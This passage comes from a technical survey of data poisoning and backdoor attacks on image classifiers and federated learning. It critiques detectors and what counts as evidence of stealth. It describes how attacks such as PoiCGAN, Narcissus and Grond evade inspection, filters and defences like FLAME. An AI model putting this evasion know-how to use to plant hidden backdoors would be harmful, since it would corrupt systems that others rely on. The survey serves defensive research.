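| Cats relabelled as dogs | 83.3 | 92 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| Narcissus backdoor, correct labels | 90 | 90 | 0 | 94 | 82 | 88.3 |
| Feature collision, correct labels | 90 | 90 | 72.7 | 87 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| Pasted patch, false labels | 66.7 | 63 | 62 | 76 | 67 | 70.3 |

The "pixel average" method picks the samples closest to the average picture of their class. "Reconstructed average" replaces that picture with one recovered from a model trained on the poisoned data. "Self-influence" measures how strongly each sample affects the training loss.

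Ten of the 20 results are worse than random choice, although a few only slightly. The worst was the reconstructed average against the Narcissus backdoor, where all 100 of the dog pictures selected as clean were poisoned. The model had probably learned the trigger as the most typical feature of a dog, so the poisoned pictures were closest to what it had learned a dog looks like. No method was best against every attack, and an owner seldom knows which attack to expect.

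None of the results was clean enough to be useful. One defence that removes backdoors failed against a pasted patch when just 3% of its supposedly clean samples were poisoned.

### Training on one part and testing on the rest

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the observation that a model trained only on clean samples should do badly on poisoned ones. It therefore searches for a way to divide the data so that a model trained on one part, $B$, has the highest possible loss on the rest:

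$$\max_B \sum_{z \notin B} \mathcal{L}(z, \theta_B), \qquad \theta_B = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

Here $z$ is a training sample, an image with its label. If $B$ contains only clean dogs, the model will do badly on cats labelled "dog". A model trained only on the mislabelled cats would also do badly on real dogs, so a high loss alone doesn't show which part is clean. Zeng and colleagues assume that poisoned samples are a minority in each class and keep the larger part for training.

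Trying every possible division would take far too long. Meta-Sift instead gives every sample a weight between 0 and 1, which is its likelihood of belonging in the training part:

1. The classifier trains briefly on all the data with equal weights.
2. A second, small network assigns each sample a weight based on its loss.
3. Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier learns from the weighted samples, and the small network changes the weights to increase the loss on the samples it leaves out.
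4. Several independently trained pairs of networks rate slightly rotated, cropped, flipped and blurred copies of each picture. The samples with the highest average weight in each class form the clean set.

Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 samples from CIFAR-10 under 12 attacks, and it never selected a poisoned one. It needed no clean data and took about 500 seconds, compared with more than 5,400 for the three older methods that require a fully trained model. In a separate test, the frequency detector caught 88.5% to 100% of poisoned pictures when Meta-Sift selected its references, about as many as with references known to be clean. With randomly selected references, it caught 0.2% to 53%.

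The method reliably finds a clean set of only about 5% of the data, which is enough to start another defence but too little to train a good model. It also works only if fewer than half of the samples in each class are poisoned. In the running example, about half of the samples labelled "pitted surface" are poisoned, so the method provides no basis for choosing which half to keep.

### Programs that check the label

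A vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text together, can check a label against its picture much as a person would. In VDC, a method Zhu and colleagues built in 2023, a language model first turns each label into questions. For "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed to fly. A vision-language model then answers the questions from the picture and also describes the picture in general terms. If fewer than half of the answers fit the label, VDC flags the sample.

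On CIFAR-10, VDC caught 99.9% of poisoned samples from six backdoor attacks, all of which used false labels, and flagged 2.75% of clean samples. In the running example, it would flag all 100 mislabelled samples and about 25 clean ones, less than a third of the professional labellers' false alarms. VDC still detected samples poisoned by image warping, because their labels were wrong.

Still, with 50 poisoned samples in 50,000, VDC would flag about 1,370 clean samples, so only 3.5% of its flags would be correct.

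VDC does somewhat worse when the classes look alike. On images of ten dog breeds, it caught 98.7% of the backdoored samples and flagged 4.1% of the clean ones. When Zhu and colleagues gave 40% of the dog images the label of the next breed on the list, VDC caught 92% of the mislabeled images and flagged 7.9% of the clean ones. Nobody has tested it on steel defects, which general-purpose models have probably seen far less often than dogs. Zhu and colleagues say that it can't detect clean-label poison.

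The researchers also tested mixtures of poison and honest label errors, and concluded that detectors built only for poison do badly on them. But SCAn, a feature detector, may still have found nearly all the poison. It caught 95% of poisoned samples when there were no other errors and 46% of all bad samples in the mixture. Poisoned samples made up about 47% of those bad samples, so SCAn would have scored about the same by finding nearly all the poison and none of the honest errors. An owner who needs to know whether a supplier is malicious might prefer a detector that ignores honest errors.

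**GAN discriminators as detectors.** Smutny (2025) trained one GAN per digit on clean handwritten digits and used the discriminators to check new pictures. A discriminator for the digit 0 should give low scores to pictures of other digits mislabelled "0". Unlike PoiCGAN's discriminator, these were trained with correct labels.

The discriminator for 0 separated the digits clearly, and most of the others separated them less clearly. The discriminator for 4 gave higher scores to 1s and 9s than to 4s, so it would have accepted them as 4s. Training a GAN only on 4s may never involve an image of a 9, and the formula for the ideal discriminator doesn't determine a score for images that are neither in the real data nor produced by the generator.

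Smutny also added noise to correctly labelled digits. Every discriminator caught all of the altered digits once the noise reached 0.2 to 0.3 (51 to 77 levels out of 255), far above the usual clean-label limits. The threshold for flagging a picture was the average score of clean pictures. If clean scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of the clean pictures would be wrongly flagged. Smutny recommends using these discriminators as a first check alongside other methods.

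### Altered artwork

Software can detect faint alterations very easily when the defender knows which program made them. Nightshade, a free tool, lets artists poison their own pictures before posting them online. For example, it alters a picture of a dog so that its features resemble a cat's to an image generator, while people still see a dog. Generators that train on enough of these pictures learn the wrong meaning of "dog". Glaze, a related tool, protects an artist's style. According to the LightShed project's website, people have downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times.

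In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) detected 99.98% of images poisoned with Nightshade, with no false alarms. Inspectors rarely have poisoned examples to work from, but the researchers made as many as they needed by running the public tools. They then trained a network to recognise what the tools add.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain how the detection works. LightShed's network tries to reconstruct only the alteration, without the picture underneath. The program then measures the entropy of the result:

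$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of pixels with the value $v$. A blank result has an entropy of 0, and a varied pattern has a higher one. LightShed flags a picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold, and subtracts the reconstructed alteration to recover something close to the original.

Martin and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade add regular patterns that follow the content of the picture. Following the content makes the patterns harder for a viewer to notice, but their regularity means a network can learn to recognize them. Using both tools on the same picture made the alteration easier to detect.

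### Visible patches that software passes

Lane detection, which finds the lane markings in a driver's view of the road, provides the opposite case. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, compared their own trigger, a patch of mud drawn by a diffusion model, with four older ones. They ran the poisoned pictures through UniDetection, a forensic tool designed to recognise generated images. These are its detection rates on two collections of road pictures:

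| Trigger | CULane | TuSimple |
|---|---|---|
| White square in the corner | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Blended-in picture | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Fixed patch beside a lane | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Scattered mud-coloured pixels | 59.3% | 35.6% |
| Mud drawn by a diffusion model | 2.7% | 0.2% |

Liao and colleagues describe the first three triggers as conspicuous and easy for a person to find, but they report no test with people. UniDetection missed at least 93% of the pictures with these triggers. It also wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of clean pictures, so its detection rates of at most 7% for the three visible triggers may be no better than chance.

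UniDetection looks for traces that image generators leave behind. A plain white square has no such traces, and it covers less than 0.1% of a CULane picture. People notice the square because it doesn't belong on a road, but UniDetection wasn't built to check for that. Liao and colleagues ran two other forensic tools on the diffusion-drawn mud, and neither detected more than 2% of it.

When asked to look for anything unusual in 100 poisoned pictures, Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from 2025, flagged 6% of those with a traffic cone as the trigger and 3% of those with mud. Cones and mud are normal on a road, so a person might not flag them either. GPT-4o had similar trouble with single pictures in the Silent Branding test. VDC gives its model the easier task of checking whether a picture fits its label.

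Some researchers combine several models. *From Detection to Correction* (2025), which protects face recognition, uses five vision-language models to check each picture for a trigger and flags the picture if at least three detect one. A vote like this helps only if each model is fairly good. If the five models made independent errors and each caught 80% of triggers, the vote would catch 94%, but if each caught only 6%, the vote would catch 0.2%.

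Checking the labels might work better on the road pictures. In one version of the attack, the false labels place every lane 60 pixels to the side of its real position. In another, they mark a road with visible lanes as having none. Someone who drew the labelled lanes over the picture could see both errors, however natural the mud looked.

### When attackers know the detector

A detector that works on existing attacks may fail against an attacker who has studied it, because the attacker can design the attack to get a low detection score. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* tested this by giving an attacker the defender's own features and scoring program. Although the attacker could only choose which labels to flip, the defense that had done best against ordinary attacks was the first to fail. Similarly, LightShed's high detection rate applies to tools its makers could study, and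 new tools could add less regular patterns.

Detectors that train on the suspect data are harder for attackers to plan for. Zeng and colleagues altered poisoned pictures so that already trained copies of Meta-Sift's networks would rate them as clean. The alterations worked on those copies, but when Meta-Sift trained new networks on the altered data, the 1,000 samples it chose were still all clean. Zeng and colleagues were testing their own method, and their results don't rule out a better attack.

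Attackers may also accept that software will flag their samples and focus on deceiving the person who checks them. Turner and colleagues developed their clean-label attack to do this. They reasoned that no attacker can evade every possible filter, but that a reviewer will probably mistake a flagged image with a plausible label for another low-quality sample.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) look for properties that attackers can't remove without weakening the attack. They argue that a small number of poisoned samples must all push the model in the same direction, which tends to leave a pattern across the collection, such as the same phrase in the captions of very different pictures. Their program compares each sample's neighbours among the pictures with its neighbours among the captions, and looks for repeated phrases that make the two sets differ.

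Across 19 attack set-ups, the program removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would discard about 22 million clean pictures from a collection of 400 million. It also removed samples from collections that had no poison, and it failed to stop some attacks designed with full knowledge of how it works.

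## Whether visual similarity shows that an attack is stealthy

Papers rarely spell out how they get from "these pictures look clean" to "this attack is stealthy". Zhao and colleagues do it in one sentence of their survey, where they write that generative attacks can produce samples "indistinguishable from legitimate data" and thereby evade detection. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

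1. The pictures in the paper are typical of the poison.
2. They look clean to an inspector.
3. The inspector knows only what the picture shows.
4. Nothing else would reveal the attack.

If all four are true, the attack is stealthy. PoiCGAN is a useful test case because Liu and colleagues present several kinds of evidence for its stealth. Their visual evidence is a table of sample pictures. For each of three datasets, it shows real pictures of the source and target classes beside pictures generated after 100, 200, 300 and 400 rounds of generator training. Liu and colleagues report no test with human viewers and no similarity score.

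### Whether the printed pictures are typical

A handful of pictures says little about the rest. If $k$ poisoned pictures chosen at random all look clean, the share of the poison that looks wrong could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

If none of a dozen randomly chosen poisoned pictures looks odd, the share of odd pictures in the full set could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. For a hundred pictures, the limit is 3%. Even a small share can matter, because an inspector may need only one odd picture to become suspicious. If 25 of 500 poisoned pictures (5%) look odd, a random dozen will include none of them more than half the time.

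The formula assumes a random choice, but authors may prefer to print their best results. Those results are still a fair sample if the attacker plants only the most convincing pictures. Jang and colleagues, for example, hid logos in training pictures and dropped the ones where the logo kept looking wrong. The reported success rate must then come from the same selected pictures, and Liu and colleagues don't describe any such selection.

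The pictures from training rounds 300 and 400 in PoiCGAN's table look more like the source class than those from round 200, but only the round 200 pictures show what the attack planted in the main experiments. Liu and colleagues train the generator for 200 rounds in their attack experiments unless they state otherwise, because longer training weakened the attack in their test on textures.

Backdoor papers can mislead in a similar way, because some attacks use a faint trigger in training and a stronger one to set off the backdoor later. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured ten attacks, including both versions of the trigger where they differed. On CIFAR-10, the Narcissus backdoor's training pictures, which are the ones someone inspecting training data would need to spot, had a PSNR of 24.2 dB, while its test pictures had a PSNR of 14.9 dB.

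### Whether they look clean to an inspector

Liu and colleagues write that even experienced observers have trouble telling the pictures apart, but they didn't ask any observers to try. Readers can't test the claim from the table either, because its columns show which pictures are poisoned. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* also prints a gallery, in which readers can try to find the poisoned picture in each row. This is a fairer presentation, but nobody counts the readers' answers. The evidence that people were guessing comes from the paper's separate test with 20 participants.

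A similarity score is not a substitute either. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) assesses the stealth of its triggers with LPIPS and SSIM, and states that LPIPS values above 0.5 are generally considered perceptible. That threshold is far too high. The students in *Hide and Seek* noticed the Instagram filter 98.6% of the time when they had the original, although the filter's average LPIPS was only 0.083. Of the 52 LPIPS values that Tajalli and colleagues report for ten attacks on four datasets, only one is above 0.5. Even BadNets, which pastes a plain patch onto the image, stays below 0.05 on every dataset.

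PoiCGAN has a stronger theoretical argument for stealth, since no inspector could tell an ideal generator's pictures from real ones by appearance. But the attack works best when training stops well before the generator reaches that ideal, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the attack's pictures would pass visual inspection.

It is still plausible that most people would accept a slightly imperfect picture of scratched steel as genuine, because few people know what such pictures should look like, and real ones are rough and grey. A small test like the one for WaNet, with 40 people and a few dozen pictures, could settle the question.

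### What else the inspector knows

The claim about experienced observers is limited to those "without access to label information", but PoiCGAN's poisoned images have wrong labels. Professional labellers who saw the labels caught about 92% of random label flips in small everyday pictures, even though the pictures showed no trace of tampering.

Steel defects are harder to tell apart than frogs and trucks, so the label would do much less to help a layman spot a poisoned image. But this concealment comes from the difficulty of the classes. It would hide ordinary label flipping just as well, so the generator adds nothing to it.

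It also matters who would look at the pictures. In federated learning, the server never receives them, so its operator cannot be the inspector. That leaves the participant that holds the poison, and there are three possibilities:

- The participant's owner is the attacker. No honest person then sees the pictures, and it makes no difference to concealment what they look like.
- An attacker has taken over the participant's computer and feeds generated pictures straight into training. The owner's auditor finds only the original pictures in storage, so the appearance of the poison again makes no difference.
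- The attacker stores the poison with the participant's other training data, where an auditor can open it. The auditor then sees the labels too.

In the last case, the auditor might not need to look at any images. Liu and colleagues have their malicious participants train only on poisoned images from round 50 onwards, and all of these images carry the target label. A count of the labels would show that a factory whose training set had covered six kinds of defect was suddenly training on "pitted surface" alone.

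A convincing picture hides PoiCGAN only from an honest person who sees the images but not the labels. This might be a reviewer who screens uploaded pictures for quality before anyone labels them. But a real photograph whose label the attacker changes later would pass the same screening.

Sun and colleagues provide evidence that the appearance of poisoned images has little effect on whether a server can detect the attack. When they reduced the models' parameters to two dimensions, models trained on VagueGAN's deliberately noisy images still lay close to those from honest participants.

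Zhao and colleagues also argue that poison is likely to go unnoticed because modern training sets are too large for anyone to check every sample. This may well be how most poison would escape people, but the size of the dataset would hide obviously altered images almost as well as subtly altered ones.

### What PoiCGAN's other evidence shows

Even if the poisoned images look normal, a federated server could still examine the models that participants send back and the accuracy of the shared model, and Liu and colleagues tested both checks.

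**Closeness of the models.** They reduced each participant's model to a point in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the models differ most. They then averaged the honest points to get a centre $u$ and the malicious points to get a centre $u_{\text{poi}}$, and defined a "model indistinguishability score":

$$\text{MIS} = \frac{1}{\|u - u_{\text{poi}}\|}$$

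PoiCGAN scored 375 on the power-line pictures, the only dataset for which the paper reports the score, and three rival attacks scored between 58 and 67. PoiCGAN's centres were therefore about six times closer together than those of the rival attacks.

The score doesn't measure how widely the points scatter around their centres, which determines whether a server could separate them. A MIS of 375 means a distance of about 0.0027. If the points in each group typically scatter by 0.001 along the line between the centres, the groups are 2.7 standard deviations apart and easy to separate. If they scatter by 0.01, the groups overlap almost completely. Liu and colleagues don't report the scatter. They say the two distributions are hard to distinguish, but also that honest and malicious models form two distinct clusters.

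A participant's model can also be close to the others in one round and still be part of a pattern that shows over many rounds. Sun and colleagues' defence computes the centre of the models each participant has sent over a period and their average distance from that centre. VagueGAN's models have fairly normal centres but suspiciously small distances. MIS measures only the distance between centres. PoiCGAN's participants also train on generated pictures round after round, so the same check might catch them, though nobody has tried it. Sun and colleagues warn that an attacker who varied the generator's settings might escape detection.

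Average accuracy over the three datasets fell from 94.0% without an attack to 85.1% with PoiCGAN. The rival attacks lowered it by more than 20 points on average, so PoiCGAN is much less damaging. But a fall of nearly nine points is not small, and because the attack began a quarter of the way through training, a server that tested the model after each round could see the accuracy fall.

Checking each class separately would reveal more. PoiCGAN needs no trigger and makes the model misclassify, on average, 83.97% of ordinary pictures of the source class, so the model can recognise at most about 16% of them. If a server tested 20 labelled pictures of scratches, a healthy model should get almost all of them right and the poisoned one about three. A backdoor passes this check because the server's test pictures don't contain the trigger.

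The best reply is that the damage is harder to notice in a system with many classes. If the test set had 100 equally common classes, misclassifying 84% of the pictures in one would lower overall accuracy by less than a percentage point. The operator would notice only by checking each class separately, and might then blame a difficult class instead of an attacker. Some operators have no labelled test pictures, so they couldn't measure the drop.

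(The abstract presents 83.97% as PoiCGAN's lead over rival attacks. In the body of the paper it is PoiCGAN's own average success rate, which is 15.57 to 30.8 points above those of its rivals. The body's version must be the right one, since a lead of 84 points would put every rival at or below 16%.)

Against three defences, Krum, RLR and FLAME, PoiCGAN still succeeded 67.17% of the time on average, while rival attacks succeeded between 16% and 30% of the time. Krum accepts the updates that lie closest to the others. RLR changes the server's learning rate according to the direction and size of the updates. FLAME groups similar updates, limits their influence and adds noise.

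| Defence and dataset | PoiCGAN's success | Best rival's success | Accuracy under PoiCGAN | Accuracy with no attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, power lines | 56.5% | 13.0% | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| RLR, steel defects | 70.0% | 55.0% | 77.3% | 94.4% |
| Krum, textures | 75.0% | 25.0% | 87.8% | 99.2% |

The defence tests are the strongest evidence in the paper because they measure whether actual defences stop the attack. But Liu and colleagues report each defence on only one dataset, so a reader can't tell whether FLAME did best because it is the best defence or because the power-line pictures suited it. Accuracy on the steel dataset was also 17 points lower than without an attack. An operator would be unlikely to miss that drop, although the defence itself may have caused part of it.

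The success rates also seem to be based on very few pictures. Those on power lines match 2, 3 and 13 out of 23, and one group of test pictures in that dataset contains 23. All the rates on the other two datasets are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 pictures. If the test sets were this small, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way for each of PoiCGAN's three rates, and about 11 for their average. PoiCGAN's lead over its rivals on power lines and textures is too large to be chance, but its lead on steel is only three pictures and could be.

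The test conditions favoured the attacker. Eight of the 20 participants, or 40%, were malicious, and the server drew ten participants for each round. If it drew them at random, at least half of the updates came from malicious participants in about a third of the rounds. Krum's mathematical guarantee covers at most three malicious participants out of ten, so it did not cover even the average round, which had four. Liu and colleagues found that success rose with the share of malicious participants. In a federation of hospitals or factories, an attacker would have to control 40% of the members to match their main setting.

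### Getting past one defence

An attack that gets past FLAME may still leave traces that another defence can find. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) tested FLAME and their own defence, FedMAST, against federated backdoors with three or four malicious participants among the ten in each round. Three of these attacks succeeded 85% to 95% of the time against FLAME, but less than 2% of the time against FedMAST.

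FedMAST combines several measurements of each update, including its size and direction, how it compares with earlier accepted updates, and how much of the change in each layer lies in a few directions. A slow shift in this last measurement is called spectral drift. One attack, LGA, copies the direction of honest updates layer by layer. Spectral drift flagged 89% of its malicious updates, and no other measurement flagged more than 1.8%. With 3DFed, in which malicious participants play coordinated roles, spectral drift flagged none of the malicious updates, while the other main measurements flagged all of them. Each attack suppressed the traces that some measurements detect but left traces that others detected.

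Across the six main attacks, FedMAST rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates. These errors fell heavily on a few participants. In one test it rejected 83% of the updates from five honest participants, although their mix of labels was much like everyone else's. The main experiments also gave FedMAST a record of 50 earlier rounds without an attack. Subramanian and colleagues built an attack designed using knowledge of how FedMAST works, and FedMAST stopped it, but they leave attacks that optimise directly against its running record for future work. They did not test PoiCGAN, so their results don't show whether FedMAST would catch it.

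### Stealth in the model's parameters

Researchers have recently asked whether backdoor attacks that are hard to see are also hard to find inside the model. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. Each attack failed against at least one defence that works on the model's parameters.

To find out why, they measured how strongly each channel of the network reacts to the trigger. (A channel is a set of units that look for the same pattern across the picture.) The measure, trigger-activated change, is

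$$\text{TAC}_k = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|f_k(x) - f_k(x_{\text{trig}})\|_2$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the output of channel $k$ for a clean picture $x$, and $x_{\text{trig}}$ is the same picture with the trigger. In most backdoored models, some channels react far more than any channel in a clean model does. Pruning deletes such channels, and fine-tuning retrains the model to weaken them. A defender can't calculate TAC without knowing the trigger, so these defences have to find the channels by other signs.

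The table gives average attack success on CIFAR-10 before and after four pruning defences and five fine-tuning defences:

| Attack | No defence | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a visible patch | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| WaNet, a slight warp | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Narcissus, faint noise and correct labels | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% |
| Grond, designed to hide in the parameters | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% |

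WaNet was the hardest backdoor for people to see in *Hide and Seek*, but it was much easier to remove than a plain patch. Xu, Liu and colleagues conjecture that a trigger that barely changes the pixels needs more influential features inside the network to work.

Grond is the best evidence that an attack can hide in the image without exposing itself elsewhere. It limits the trigger to 8/255. After each pass through the training data, it also finds the channels that could amplify their input unusually strongly and resets their weights to the layer's average. Over time, the backdoor spreads across the network instead of settling in a few channels. This requires control of the training process, which someone who only plants images doesn't have. A backdoor that survives repair has not necessarily gone undetected, but Grond also evaded the detection methods in the tests published with it.

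Tajalli and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Grond, measured the traces that ten attacks left in the images, in the network's features and in its parameters, for 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poison rate. Different image measures mostly agreed with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.69 within each dataset. The average correlation between image measures and parameter measures was −0.28, so attacks that left fainter traces in the images tended, if anything, to leave stronger ones in the parameters. No attack left the smallest traces in all three places. Grond was the most balanced, but even it ranked near the middle in the place where it did worst.

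The correlation of −0.28 is good evidence that a faint trigger doesn't predict faint traces in the parameters. It doesn't show that attackers must trade one kind of stealth for another, because it is weak and the 76 combinations come from only ten attacks, several of which were designed to hide in one particular place.

An attack can also appear stealthy because it failed. At a poison rate of 0.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours left almost no trace on one measure of the network's features. But it succeeded less than 5% of the time, so there was hardly a backdoor to detect. On another feature measure, it scored about the same as some attacks that worked.

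*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) also finds no positive link between how well an attack hides from the eye and how well it hides in the model. It scores attacks by how differently a network processes clean and poisoned images during training, and a lower score means the attack is better hidden. On CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate, the visible BadNets patch had the best score of six attacks (0.28), while FTrojan, whose poisoned images are nearly identical to the originals, had the worst (0.55).

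However, the two studies disagree about BadNets. Tajalli and colleagues rate patch attacks as leaving large traces in both features and parameters. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* itself includes a plot in which BadNets pictures quickly form a separate cluster in the network's features, where a detector could look for them. "Stealthy inside the model" is therefore as ambiguous as "looks clean", because it depends on what is measured.

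These results apply to PoiCGAN only by analogy, because it has no trigger whose effect on a channel could be measured. But they do show that poisoned images can look clean and still leave detectable traces in the model trained on them.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Tajalli and colleagues recommend that authors report an attack's success together with the evidence of stealth, and say where they looked for traces. They also recommend including at least one measurement from each place before calling an attack stealthy in general. For poisoned images, authors should also say what the inspector knew, especially whether they saw the labels.

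| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A few printed pictures | Some of the poison can look like this | How much of it does, and whether an inspector would notice |
| PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS | The altered pictures are close to their originals by that measure | Whether people notice the change |
| A test in which people see only the images | People with this briefing can or can't pick out these pictures | What they would find with the labels |
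| A test in which people see images and labels | How well they find this kind of poison | How many they would miss if poison were rarer |
| Little change in overall accuracy | A routine accuracy check would probably pass the model | Damage to a single class, or a backdoor |
| Parameters close to those of honest models | A defence that compares those distances will have more difficulty | Patterns over time, or in measurements that nobody took |
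| Success against named defences | Those defences don't stop the attack under the tested conditions | Other defences, other datasets and fewer malicious participants |
| Measurements of images, features and parameters, with the success rate | Where a working attack leaves larger or smaller traces | Whether a new kind of measurement would expose it |
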